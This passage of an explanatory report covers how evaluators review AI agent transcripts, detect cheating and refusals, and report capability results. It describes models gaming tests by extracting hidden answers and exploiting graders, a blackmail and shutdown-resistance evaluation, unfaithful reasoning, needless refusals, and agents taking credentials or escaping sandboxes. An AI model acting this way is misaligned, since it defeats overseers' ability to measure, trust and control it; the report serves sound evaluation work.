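They first collected the logs in a database, removed incomplete runs and put the scores and other details in a standard form. Then they read some low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so they defined refusal as a fault.

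The evaluators' first scanner searched the model's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals, but models refuse in many ways, so they wrote a scanner that asks a language model to put each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoiding the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal. They tried it on ten transcripts, then on ten more. The scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of classifying the attempt, so they changed its prompt to make clear that it was reading a finished record.

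To validate the scanner, they compared its output with human labels. One researcher labelled a quarter of the dataset, which was enough for a fairly objective fault like refusal. On the yes-or-no question of whether the agent had refused, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines the share of the scanner's detections that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds, and 1 is perfect. Across all four categories, 99.0% of its labels were right. (The write-up names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in connection with this test, so it isn't clear which model these figures describe.)

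The evaluators had to revise the scanner despite its high agreement with human labels. Some models had abandoned a challenge after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken, and the original definition of an indirect refusal didn't clearly cover this. The evaluators widened the definition and validated the scanner again before using it on the full set. Comparing the scanner's labels with human labels can't reveal a problem with the definition if both are based on it.

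Refusals are also easier to detect than many other faults. A scanner for subtle cheating needs more information, such as the intended solution, and may miss details in the middle of a long transcript. Dividing the transcript into shorter parts helps, unless the evidence is spread across several of them. Evaluators have to validate the scanner again whenever they change the model it uses, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

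### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025 AISI reported a study of nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 of its private capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than two working years to read 6,390 transcripts of 10,000 words each.

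AISI's staff started by reading failed attempts at ten tasks. They then measured features that can be computed without a language model, such as the length of each transcript and how often the model used its tools. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of B4's messages were refusals, usually entered through the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

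If a model refuses 30% of its attempts and solves 21% of the total, it has solved 30% of the attempts it didn't refuse. This higher solve rate could still be misleading, since the model may refuse some kinds of task more than others. The best remedy is to fix the refusals and rerun the attempts.

AISI next searched for set phrases. A standard refusal appeared in 10% of the transcripts from another model, B5, and a usage policy warning in 31%. Finally, a language model checked individual messages in a subset of transcripts for statements such as claims that the task couldn't be solved with the information given. These scans flagged very few of B5's messages. The two results are compatible because the phrase search covered more transcripts and counted any transcript with at least one refusal, whereas the scans measured the share of messages flagged. But an evaluator who had used only the scans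 could have concluded that B5 had no refusal problem.

The study also found that two of the reasoning models hardly used any reasoning, even though AISI had set their reasoning level to high. This problem would not have shown up in the scores.

Scanning message by message was more reliable than giving the scanner a whole transcript. It cost about £30 per scanner to check 90 failed attempts, or 33 pence per attempt, with each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens. If the cost rose in proportion to the cap, one scanner would cost nearly £7 for a run of 50 million tokens, close to the $10 that such a run itself costs on average. Evaluators who want to use ten scanners may therefore have to apply cheap checks first and use language models only on transcripts that look unusual.

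AISI validated these scans only by spot-checking some positive and negative results, and acknowledged that statistical validation would have been better. B4's refusals are well established, since the message counts, the phrase search and the scans are all evidence of them, but the exact percentages from the scans are less certain.

### Searching for cheating

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models review each transcript for signs of cheating. They receive a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count and a category for anything else. They also receive the original score and the intended solution, such as a write-up of how to solve a hacking challenge. Without the solution, a reviewer may mistake an unusual but honest method for cheating or accept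 a shortcut as a legitimate solution.

Each reviewer gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag that the cheating led directly to a successful result. CAISI reports cases where the reviewers' average confidence is at least 5. One reviewer can't trigger a report alone, since scores of 10, 1 and 1 average only 4. This reduces false alarms, but it could miss a clever trick that only one reviewer recognised. A person should also read any successful run on an important task in which even one reviewer was very confident of cheating.

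AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that every model examined in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive. To detect cheating, AISI had a language model review the reasoning and actions in each run. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how often it misses cheating.

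GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

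AISI describes these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They are lower bounds only if the monitor raises few false alarms. For example, if it caught 80% of real attempts and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate would be nearly 16%. If it also flagged 5% of runs without an attempt, the true rate would be about 10%.

Asking the models about cheating could not replace monitoring them, because they didn't consistently admit to an attempt and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took it anyway. A scanner therefore has to examine the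 model's actions as well as what it wrote about them.

All these figures are for attempts to cheat. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It also says this review makes reliable results slower to produce. Running more tests adds to the review work.

### How much a score can depend on cheating

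METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this review. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, in three ways:

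| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. At the alarm level of about 19 hours used in the scheduling section's example, the standard method would clear the model, but either of the others would trigger a deep evaluation.

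The results differ so much because a cheating attempt provides little information about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 36 honest failures and 14 cases of cheating. If it could have solved none of those 14 honestly, its success rate is 50%. If it could have solved all of them, the rate is 64%. Discarding the 14 attempts gives 58%, which is right only if the model is as good at the tasks it cheated on as at the rest. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, discarding those attempts would overstate its ability. In METR's case, discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

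Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for tracking a trend, but not cautious enough for deciding whether a model is below a capability threshold. An evaluator can report two scores, one counting cheating as failure and one counting it as success, and should then close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks if the two scores would lead to different decisions. Clearer instructions might also reduce cheating, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

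In cyber evaluations, a model that breaks into the grading server hasn't solved the intended task, but it has shown some real ability to attack computers. Evaluators should record this separately instead of counting it only as a failure.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was sensible, but it means METR's own time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion.

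### Following a long run with Transect

Scanners find particular faults, but a reviewer may also need to understand how a whole run developed. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an open-source package for this on an AI research task. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to develop a way of detecting when changes in incoming data make a model less accurate, and write a paper about it. The agent used 79 sub-agents, received 57 messages from a human operator and generated about 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 16 working weeks to read at 250 words a minute. The sub-agents produced 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's transcript would miss most of the work.

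Transect, which extends Inspect Scout, starts from a reusable description of a family of evaluations. Evaluators supply the task's background and define the kinds of activity they want to identify, with expert help where needed. Some scanners then extract recorded events, such as operator messages or compactions. Others use language models to divide the run into phases and label them.

The package puts all of this on one timeline, with a link from each event and label to the original transcript. In the example, the agent spent most of its effort on operational work and on producing the manuscript, with little sign that it spent a sustained period forming hypotheses. A reviewer who graded only the finished paper might easily have missed this. This is only one run, so it doesn't establish how the model usually does research.

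Fixing the categories in advance makes it harder for analysts to fool themselves. An analyst who chooses the judge, the rubric and the unit of analysis after seeing the results can find support for many different interpretations in a transcript of this length. Transect records these choices. It can also have one model judge the same material several times, or several models judge it separately, and a verifier can recheck doubtful labels and some others chosen at random.

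However, Pilditch and colleagues stress that consistent labels aren't necessarily correct, because all the judges may make the same mistake. Also, the labels for sub-agents describe what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. A reviewer looking for cheating or an attack on an outside system should therefore follow the links and read the sub-agents' actions.

### Having an agent investigate the evaluation

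Prism, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code, uses agents to run experiments on the evaluation itself. Thomson developed it at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. One agent proposes explanations, a second finds small changes to the evaluation that would test them, a third runs the different versions, and a fourth compares the transcripts. The third agent reports whether the runs worked but not how the model behaved, so that the first agent's expectations have less influence on the analysis.

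Thomson tested Prism on a well-known evaluation in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The evaluation measures how often the model resorts to blackmail, so it tests propensity rather than capability, but its scoring problem could also arise in capability tests.

Prism removed three instructions from the prompts, including one that encouraged independent work. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate on the evaluation's main built-in score fell from 78% to 26%. But Prism's scanners detected the model still using the affair as leverage in 90% of runs, compared with 96% before, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had mostly stopped threatening the executive directly and started asking sympathetic colleagues to pressure him.

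The built-in score missed this because it required an email to the executive, the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and a language model's judgement that the email was blackmail. If Prism's scanners are right and the built-in score produced no false positives, the score's sensitivity fell from about 0.81 to 0.29 between the two versions. Correcting both results with a single estimate of sensitivity would have left most of the false improvement. Evaluators therefore need to validate a grader on every model and on every version of a test they want to compare.

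Prism also produced a false alarm. In one scanner's results, removing an instruction appeared to cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resisting shutdown from 88% to 55%. Prism's checks had rated this scanner as only marginally reliable, with a kappa of 0.52 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). When Prism repeated the experiment with more runs and a scanner with a kappa of 0.80, the rates were 78% and 75%, and the apparent effect disappeared.

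No person intervened in these experiments, but Thomson chose the evaluation and the broad question. The detailed comparison with the built-in scores came only after the investigation, when Thomson asked for more analysis. The follow-up report also corrected an earlier overstatement of how often the model disguised its threat as a complaint to company officials. Thomson acknowledges that current models still struggle to decide which research questions matter.

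The nine rounds of experiments and the follow-up cost about $110 in model usage fees, plus use of an existing Claude subscription. At that price, evaluators could try the method on each new test before relying on the test. Long cyber ranges would cost far more, because every change to the test requires another set of runs.

### Which transcripts people should still read

People should read every transcript that could by itself change a decision. This includes the first success by any model on a task close to a capability threshold, and every success that a scanner flags as possible cheating. If the grader's false passes could account for the observed success rate, as in the 5% example, people should read every successful transcript.

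Evaluators need to be more selective about which failures they review. The most useful are those where the model came close, refused, hit a limit or had repeated tool errors, because a small fix might turn them into successes. Evaluators should also look at models that fail easy tasks but solve harder ones, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps.

Reading a random sample of the remaining transcripts is essential, because the scanners may have missed something that nobody thought to look for. The rule of three, explained in the section on compute, gives a rough sample size. If people read 60 transcripts and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that faults affect no more than about 5% of the remaining transcripts. A fault in 5% of runs may hardly matter for an average score, but a claim that a model is safe because it never succeeds needs a much larger sample.

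Evaluators can use the same sample to estimate how many cases a scanner misses. Suppose the scanner flags 50 of 400 runs for cheating, and people read all 50 and confirm 30. They also read 60 of the 350 unflagged runs and find three more cases, or 5%. This suggests that the scanner missed 17 or 18 cases in total, so the real cheating rate is about 12% and the scanner catches about 63% of cases. With just three cases in the sample, the real rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 20%. If the decision depends on where in that range the rate falls, people have to read more of the unflagged runs.

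Evaluators should keep the random sample separate from the transcripts they select for looking suspicious, because mixing the two would make faults seem more common than they are. The random sample should include transcripts from each target model and each type of task, and evaluators should weight the results if some groups are overrepresented.

For a round of 400 runs, these rules might select 40 transcripts for a reason and 60 at random. At 40 minutes each, 100 transcripts take about 67 hours to read, or roughly two working days for a team of four. Runs with budgets of 50 million tokens or more can take far longer. For these, people can read the start, the end, and about five turns on either side of each flagged event, and read a few transcripts in full to check that this approach isn't missing much.

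Teams that test every month can spread the random sample over several rounds, reading perhaps 15 transcripts in each, as long as the tasks, scaffold and scanners stay the same and the checkpoints come from the same model. A new model needs a fresh sample of 60 transcripts, because it may refuse, fail or cheat in ways that earlier models didn't.

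## Producing and publishing reports

Once people have checked the transcripts, someone who did not run the test has to decide what to do about the result. That person may be a regulator or an executive who can delay a release, and is unlikely to read the logs. A score of 31% means little to them unless they also know which checkpoint the evaluators tested, what kind of attacker they assumed, how hard the tasks were, how much elicitation the model got and how many tokens it could use. They also need to know how reliable the grader is, how uncertain the score is, what went wrong, and whether the evaluators think the model is below the capability threshold.

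Writing all this by hand for every checkpoint would cancel much of the time that automated testing saves.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They think the checklist would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests.

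A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it meets only the stated minimum for that criterion. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and a full point also requires the number of runs. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer's report gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

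The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. The table shows which parts a program could fill from an evaluation's logs.

| Group | What a program can fill in | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | A sample task and answer | The threat model, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the sample is typical and safe to print |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number and format of tasks, the grading model and its prompt, agreement between graders | Who wrote and checked the answer key, and the human graders' qualifications |
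| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, token limits | How the tested version differs in capability from the released one, and how hard the evaluators tried to get round its safeguards |
| Model performance (3) | Average and best scores, intervals, number of runs, results under other conditions | Which of these scores matters most for the threat |
| Baseline (5) | Human scores, once someone has collected them | How the participants were recruited and motivated, or why there is no human comparison |
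| Interpretation (5) | Dates of the last run and of release | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, and any disagreements |

On a rough count, a program could complete about 11 of the 28 criteria without help, nearly all of them about grading and scores.

Automated elicitation makes it easier to document how thorough the elicitation was, which is one of the hardest parts of a report to write. In an example that McCaslin and colleagues invented to show good practice, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, and readers have to trust that they were diligent. An automated search records every scaffold it tries and its score. Evaluators can then report, for example, that the search tried 60 scaffolds and that the last five rounds brought no gain, and an outside reviewer with access to the logs can confirm this.

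Some of the fields that need a person are worthless unless that person fills them in before the results are known. In another of the invented examples, the evaluators register with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work at an expert level, while a higher score would only call for more testing. A language model could easily write a persuasive threshold after seeing the results, but that threshold would prove nothing. Teams that test every month can register a threshold once and use it for many rounds.

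STREAM grades how well an evaluation is reported, not the quality of the evaluation itself. A bad test could get full marks if the developer described it completely, although outsiders would then have enough information to see that it was bad.

### The same result written badly and well

Suppose a developer has set its cyber threshold at solving half of a task suite, and a new model solves 31%. A bad report might read:

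> The model scored 31% on our cyber suite, below our threshold of 50%, so it does not have the capability of concern.

Suppose also that, before the test, the evaluators had registered a stricter rule with an outside institute. They would rule the capability out only if the whole 95% interval was below 50% for an attacker willing to spend $500 per attempt. A better entry for the same invented test fits on a page:

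| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Checkpoint K-7, safeguards off. The release version will have two more weeks of training. | Program and person |
| Threat | A small criminal group without exploit writers, attacking a company of about 100 staff | Person |
| Tasks | 40 held-out tasks that take a skilled human 1 to 20 hours, with five runs each. No active defenders. | Program and person |
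| Elicitation | 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds raised the held-out score from 19% to 31%. On an older model, the same eliciting agent recovered 80% of the gain that people achieved. | Program |
| Token budget | 50 million per run. Each of the last two doublings added 4 points. | Program |
| Grading | A program checked the flags. People read all 71 runs that captured a flag and 60 of the others. | Program and person |
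| Result | 62 honest successes in 200 runs, or 31% (95% interval 20% to 42%) | Program |
| Known faults | Nine more runs captured the flag by cheating and count as failures. Counting them as successes would give 35.5%. | Program and person |
| Threshold | Not ruled out. For the $500 attacker the estimate is 46% (35% to 57%). | Person |
| What would change this | A test at 400 million tokens with the whole interval below 50% | Person |

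The interval for the measured score assumes, as in the earlier example on grading, that half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks. The standard error is then

√(0.31 × 0.69 × (0.5/40 + 0.5/200)) ≈ 0.057,

and about twice this on either side of 31% gives 20% to 42%. A reader who stopped there would still conclude that the model is below the threshold.

At $1.20 per million tokens, however, $500 buys slightly more than 400 million tokens, which is three doublings above the tested budget. If each doubling keeps adding 4 points, the score rises by 12. If the 12 points gained by the search are only 80% of what people could have gained, skilled elicitation would add another three. The estimate for this attacker is therefore 31 + 12 + 3 = 46%, and the same margin of 11 points gives a range of 35% to 57%. The true range is wider, because both adjustments are guesses based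 on past results. Based on the better report, the model goes to a deep evaluation instead of being cleared, as it would have been under the bad one.

### Having an AI system draft the report

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried an agent on a similar task in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as whether a company publishes the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk evaluations. For the six companies that had not submitted reports on themselves, the researchers collected the information both by hand and with an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 4.

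For each indicator, the agent received a definition, the criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could make up to ten web searches, restricted to sites such as the company's website and code pages, and extract text from PDFs. It then had to return a score of 0 or 1, its confidence, the evidence with links, anything missing, and a justification.

The comparison covered the information that each side found. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 of the 100 indicators and less on eight, so the two found much the same on about 79. (The index also reports 89.4% agreement on scores, but that is between pairs of human scorers.)

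The agent did best when facts were scattered across many pages. On the 36 indicators about how people use a model and how the company monitors that use, it found extra information on 8.7 on average and missed some on 2.7. On the 34 about training data, computing power and other inputs, it found extra information on only 0.5 and missed some on 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because information about inputs is usually in a few documents that need close reading. Writing an evaluation report also depends on close reading, for instance of the transcript in which a model first solves a task near the threshold, so it is probably one of the harder jobs to give an agent.

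The researchers' errors were mostly omissions, while the agent both missed things and reported material that looked relevant but wasn't. It often took expertise to recognize that material as irrelevant. The researchers reviewed everything the agent found, and no AI system proposed or decided a published score. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a low error rate is a problem in a long document. If a draft has 60 factual claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 95% chance of at least one error.

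It therefore makes sense to have a program, rather than the language model, copy scores, budgets and version names directly from the logs. The model can then write the sentences around them, with a link from each claim to the message or log entry that supports it, so that a reviewer can check most claims quickly.

Links don't help with omissions, since a fault the draft leaves out has no claim to check. Evaluators could have the agent write reports on old evaluations with known faults, and count how many of those faults it mentions. They should also avoid using the target model to draft the report on itself, for the same reasons it is a poor sole judge of its own elicitation.

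### What changes when reports come every month

Readers of monthly reports on the same series of models mainly want to know what has changed. If the score has gone from 27% to 31%, the report should also list any changes to the tasks, scaffold, token budget or grader, which a program can find by comparing the two logs. Fixed fields also make it easier to compare reports from different companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

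Comparing each version only with the last one can hide a trend. If capability grows by 5% a month, each change may look minor in its report, but the total growth after a year is 80%. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers compare a model with other models, because those keep improving too. Each report should therefore also compare the model with a fixed baseline, such as the score of human experts or of the last model to have a deep evaluation.

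A bigger worry is that people will stop reading the reports. An executive who has received 11 reports of no important change may not open the twelfth. Routine results could go into an archive that anyone in the company can search, while the executive gets a one-page report only when a model passes the alarm level, a test breaks or an earlier deep evaluation goes out of date. But then an executive who hears nothing can't tell whether all is well or the pipeline has crashed, so they should still get one line a month with the date of the last completed test.

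### Public trackers

Outside organisations have started to publish their own running comparisons. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

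The gap between the first and last of these is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could be. If each model had attempted each scenario five times, those rates would mean one case of cheating and about five in 125 runs. Two models equally prone to cheating would differ by that much about a fifth of the time. Readers are more likely to take such differences seriously when a ranking omits uncertainty intervals.

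Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in some of the companies it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of the company's platform, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating. This isn't evidence of bias. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model came last in its test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the rankings if they could rerun some of the tests.

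FAR.AI, a nonprofit, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that measures how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI searches for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard lists the cost as more than $14,200. This is a good way to report a negative result, because readers can see how hard the evaluators tried.

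These results cover how models behave and how well their safeguards work, so they can't replace a capability evaluation. They can help interpret one, because a dangerous capability matters much more if anyone can access it for $58.

### Hazardous details

A full report on a dangerous capability could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details from a report if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Developers can also black out parts of a sample task, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on reporting tiers for biological evaluations.

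Automatic publication needs stricter rules, because a report may go out before anyone has read it. The program should release only fields that someone has approved in advance, such as scores and token budgets, and hold back all free text until a person has cleared it. Even task names can be risky to publish, because attackers can learn from a list of newly solved tasks which steps of an attack the latest model can help with.

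An outside body would also struggle to write a new statement every week. It could instead inspect the pipeline once, confirm what the program withholds and why, and then check a few randomly chosen reports.

### What developers must publish, and who signs

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. The reports must describe the safeguards and any remaining risk, and the guide offers one format for all three. Developers can have a model available internally before they announce it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for at least six weeks.

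Developers sometimes have to produce a document without having to publish it, as with the safety frameworks they give to the EU's AI Office.

Company policies can also add deadlines. Under Anthropic's timetable for Risk Reports, a finding made the day after one report's cut-off might not be reported for about seven months, unless it is serious enough to require a separate analysis. Monthly testing does little for the public if the results come out twice a year, but short entries like the one above could keep people informed between reports.

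It is often unclear who is responsible for a report's conclusion. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve company frameworks and found that most don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic's framework described in any detail a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

At least two named people should normally sign a report. The lead evaluator signs that it is accurate, and an executive signs for the decision. An agent that drafted the text can't take responsibility for either. The evaluator's signature should be enough for routine results far below the alarm level, because an executive who had to sign all of those would soon stop reading them.

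When results are near a threshold, reviewers need time to consider the report before they sign it. STREAM asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, because some teams have had only days or hours. It also asks them to report any notable disagreements and how the company dealt with them. Faster drafting could make the time pressure worse, since people may be tempted to approve a report the same day if it looks finished an hour after the last run. A company could require at least three working days between the draft and the signatures, and print any dissent from the evaluation team next to the conclusion.

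## Building new tests when models outgrow the old ones

Models eventually solve nearly every task in a suite, however well evaluators run and grade it. Scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several popular benchmarks that have needed successors within two years, including METR's time-horizon suite. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

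### Why repeating a saturated test doesn't help

A simple model from educational testing shows what evaluators lose. It gives each AI model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half of the time. A model one unit better solves it 73% of the time, a difference evaluators can easily detect. If a model's ability is four units above the task's difficulty, a one-unit improvement raises its success rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%. At 98.2%, evaluators would need about 14 times as many runs to measure ability as precisely as at 50%.

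If a model solves every task in a suite, more runs can't show how far its ability exceeds the hardest task. A few broken tasks make the results harder to interpret, since any remaining failures may be due to faults in the tasks rather than the model's limits. A saturated suite is still useful for comparing smaller models and noticing when a new version has got worse.

### Having a model write the tasks

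The quickest source of new tasks is another AI model. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for a target model, which can be the same model. The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and the system then works in a loop:

1. The scientist reads a random sample of tasks from the archive.
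2. It writes a new family of tasks in Python, with instructions for the target and a way to score the answers. It looks for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the target solves the tasks.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discards it if it isn't "interestingly new".
4. The target attempts the remaining tasks several times, reasoning step by step.
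5. The system stores the tasks, recording consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

A program scores tasks that have a single right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. In one experiment, GPT-4o also served as the scientist, which proposes tasks, and the target, which attempts them. Over 5,000 rounds, this produced 1,330 new tasks, from Sudoku to legal interpretation, for about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, double the result and subtract 4.

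Participants in an online survey considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores agreed fairly well with human judgements (F1 score of 0.86), but they were slightly too high and agreed less on very difficult tasks. Faulty tasks can still get through. One that Lu and colleagues highlight as a success asks for a description of an object from three views. Read literally, the front view makes the object seven units tall and the side view makes it five, so no object fits both.

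A small share of broken tasks becomes a serious problem once evaluators select for difficulty. Suppose 78 of 1,000 tasks are broken and impossible to pass, and the model being tested solves 90% of the other 922. It fails 92 good tasks and 78 broken ones, so 46% of the tasks that look hard are broken. If a better model solves 99% of the good tasks, about 90% of its failures are on broken ones. An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that the best model fails could easily build a suite that never saturates because much of it is impossible.

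Automated discovery is most useful for finding skills that nobody thought to test. The tasks in this experiment were mostly short exercises in ordinary skills, and step-by-step reasoning was the only elicitation method, so a failure is weak evidence of what the target model could do with tools and a good scaffold. A multi-day network attack task is also much harder to write than a riddle, because the task's author has to build a working network and show that someone can break into it.

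### Generating scenarios to test behaviour

Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, generate conversations instead of exercises. In Petri, a researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an agent discovering fraud at the company where it works. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model being tested calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for several kinds of behaviour, including deception.

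Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour and works in four stages. It analyses what the behaviour involves, writes varied scenarios that might produce it, runs them with the target model, and rates how strongly the behaviour appeared. Researchers can then estimate how often the behaviour occurs across the scenarios and generate new scenarios for the next model.

Both tools measure a model's tendencies more than the limits of its abilities. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, Anthropic similarly said it was mainly interested in propensities for harmful action. Simulated tools are also poor tests of hacking skill. If the auditor invents the output of an attack command, a successful attack shows only that the auditor judged it plausible. Evaluators can use both tools to look for refusals or signs of evaluation awareness before a capability test, but they need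 a real environment to confirm that an exploit works.

### Fixed tests, real use and AI auditors

*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026), published in December, describes how OpenAI studies its models' behavior by combining fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits by AI agents.

Fixed tests let OpenAI compare generations of models and check whether a fix has worked, but they cover only known risks. They can also go out of date before models pass them, because a newer model may detect that a test environment is artificial when an older one did not. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them.

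This can make a model look worse as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse on the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its score substantially.

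The tests were matched only approximately to real use, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason to state the goal of a capability task plainly. Doing so could spoil a test of whether a model respects warnings without prompting, but it does no harm in a test of whether a model can break into a server.

Developers can build new tests from failures they observe when a model is in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of an OpenAI model for very long tasks, which revealed failures that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new evaluations. The company also builds tests from real conversations to estimate how often a problem will occur after release, but it doesn't expect this method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles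 100 million messages a day, such behaviour could still occur almost 500 times a day. OpenAI found that a version of the method that uses public conversations is least accurate for technical and agentic problems, which are the most relevant to cyber evaluations.

The AI auditors get a lot of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that they found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, inventing records and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, OpenAI cautions that such findings depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. If an auditor makes 500 attempts to provoke an escape and one succeeds, it has shown that an escape is possible, but the rate of one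 in 500 reflects the auditor's search as much as the model.

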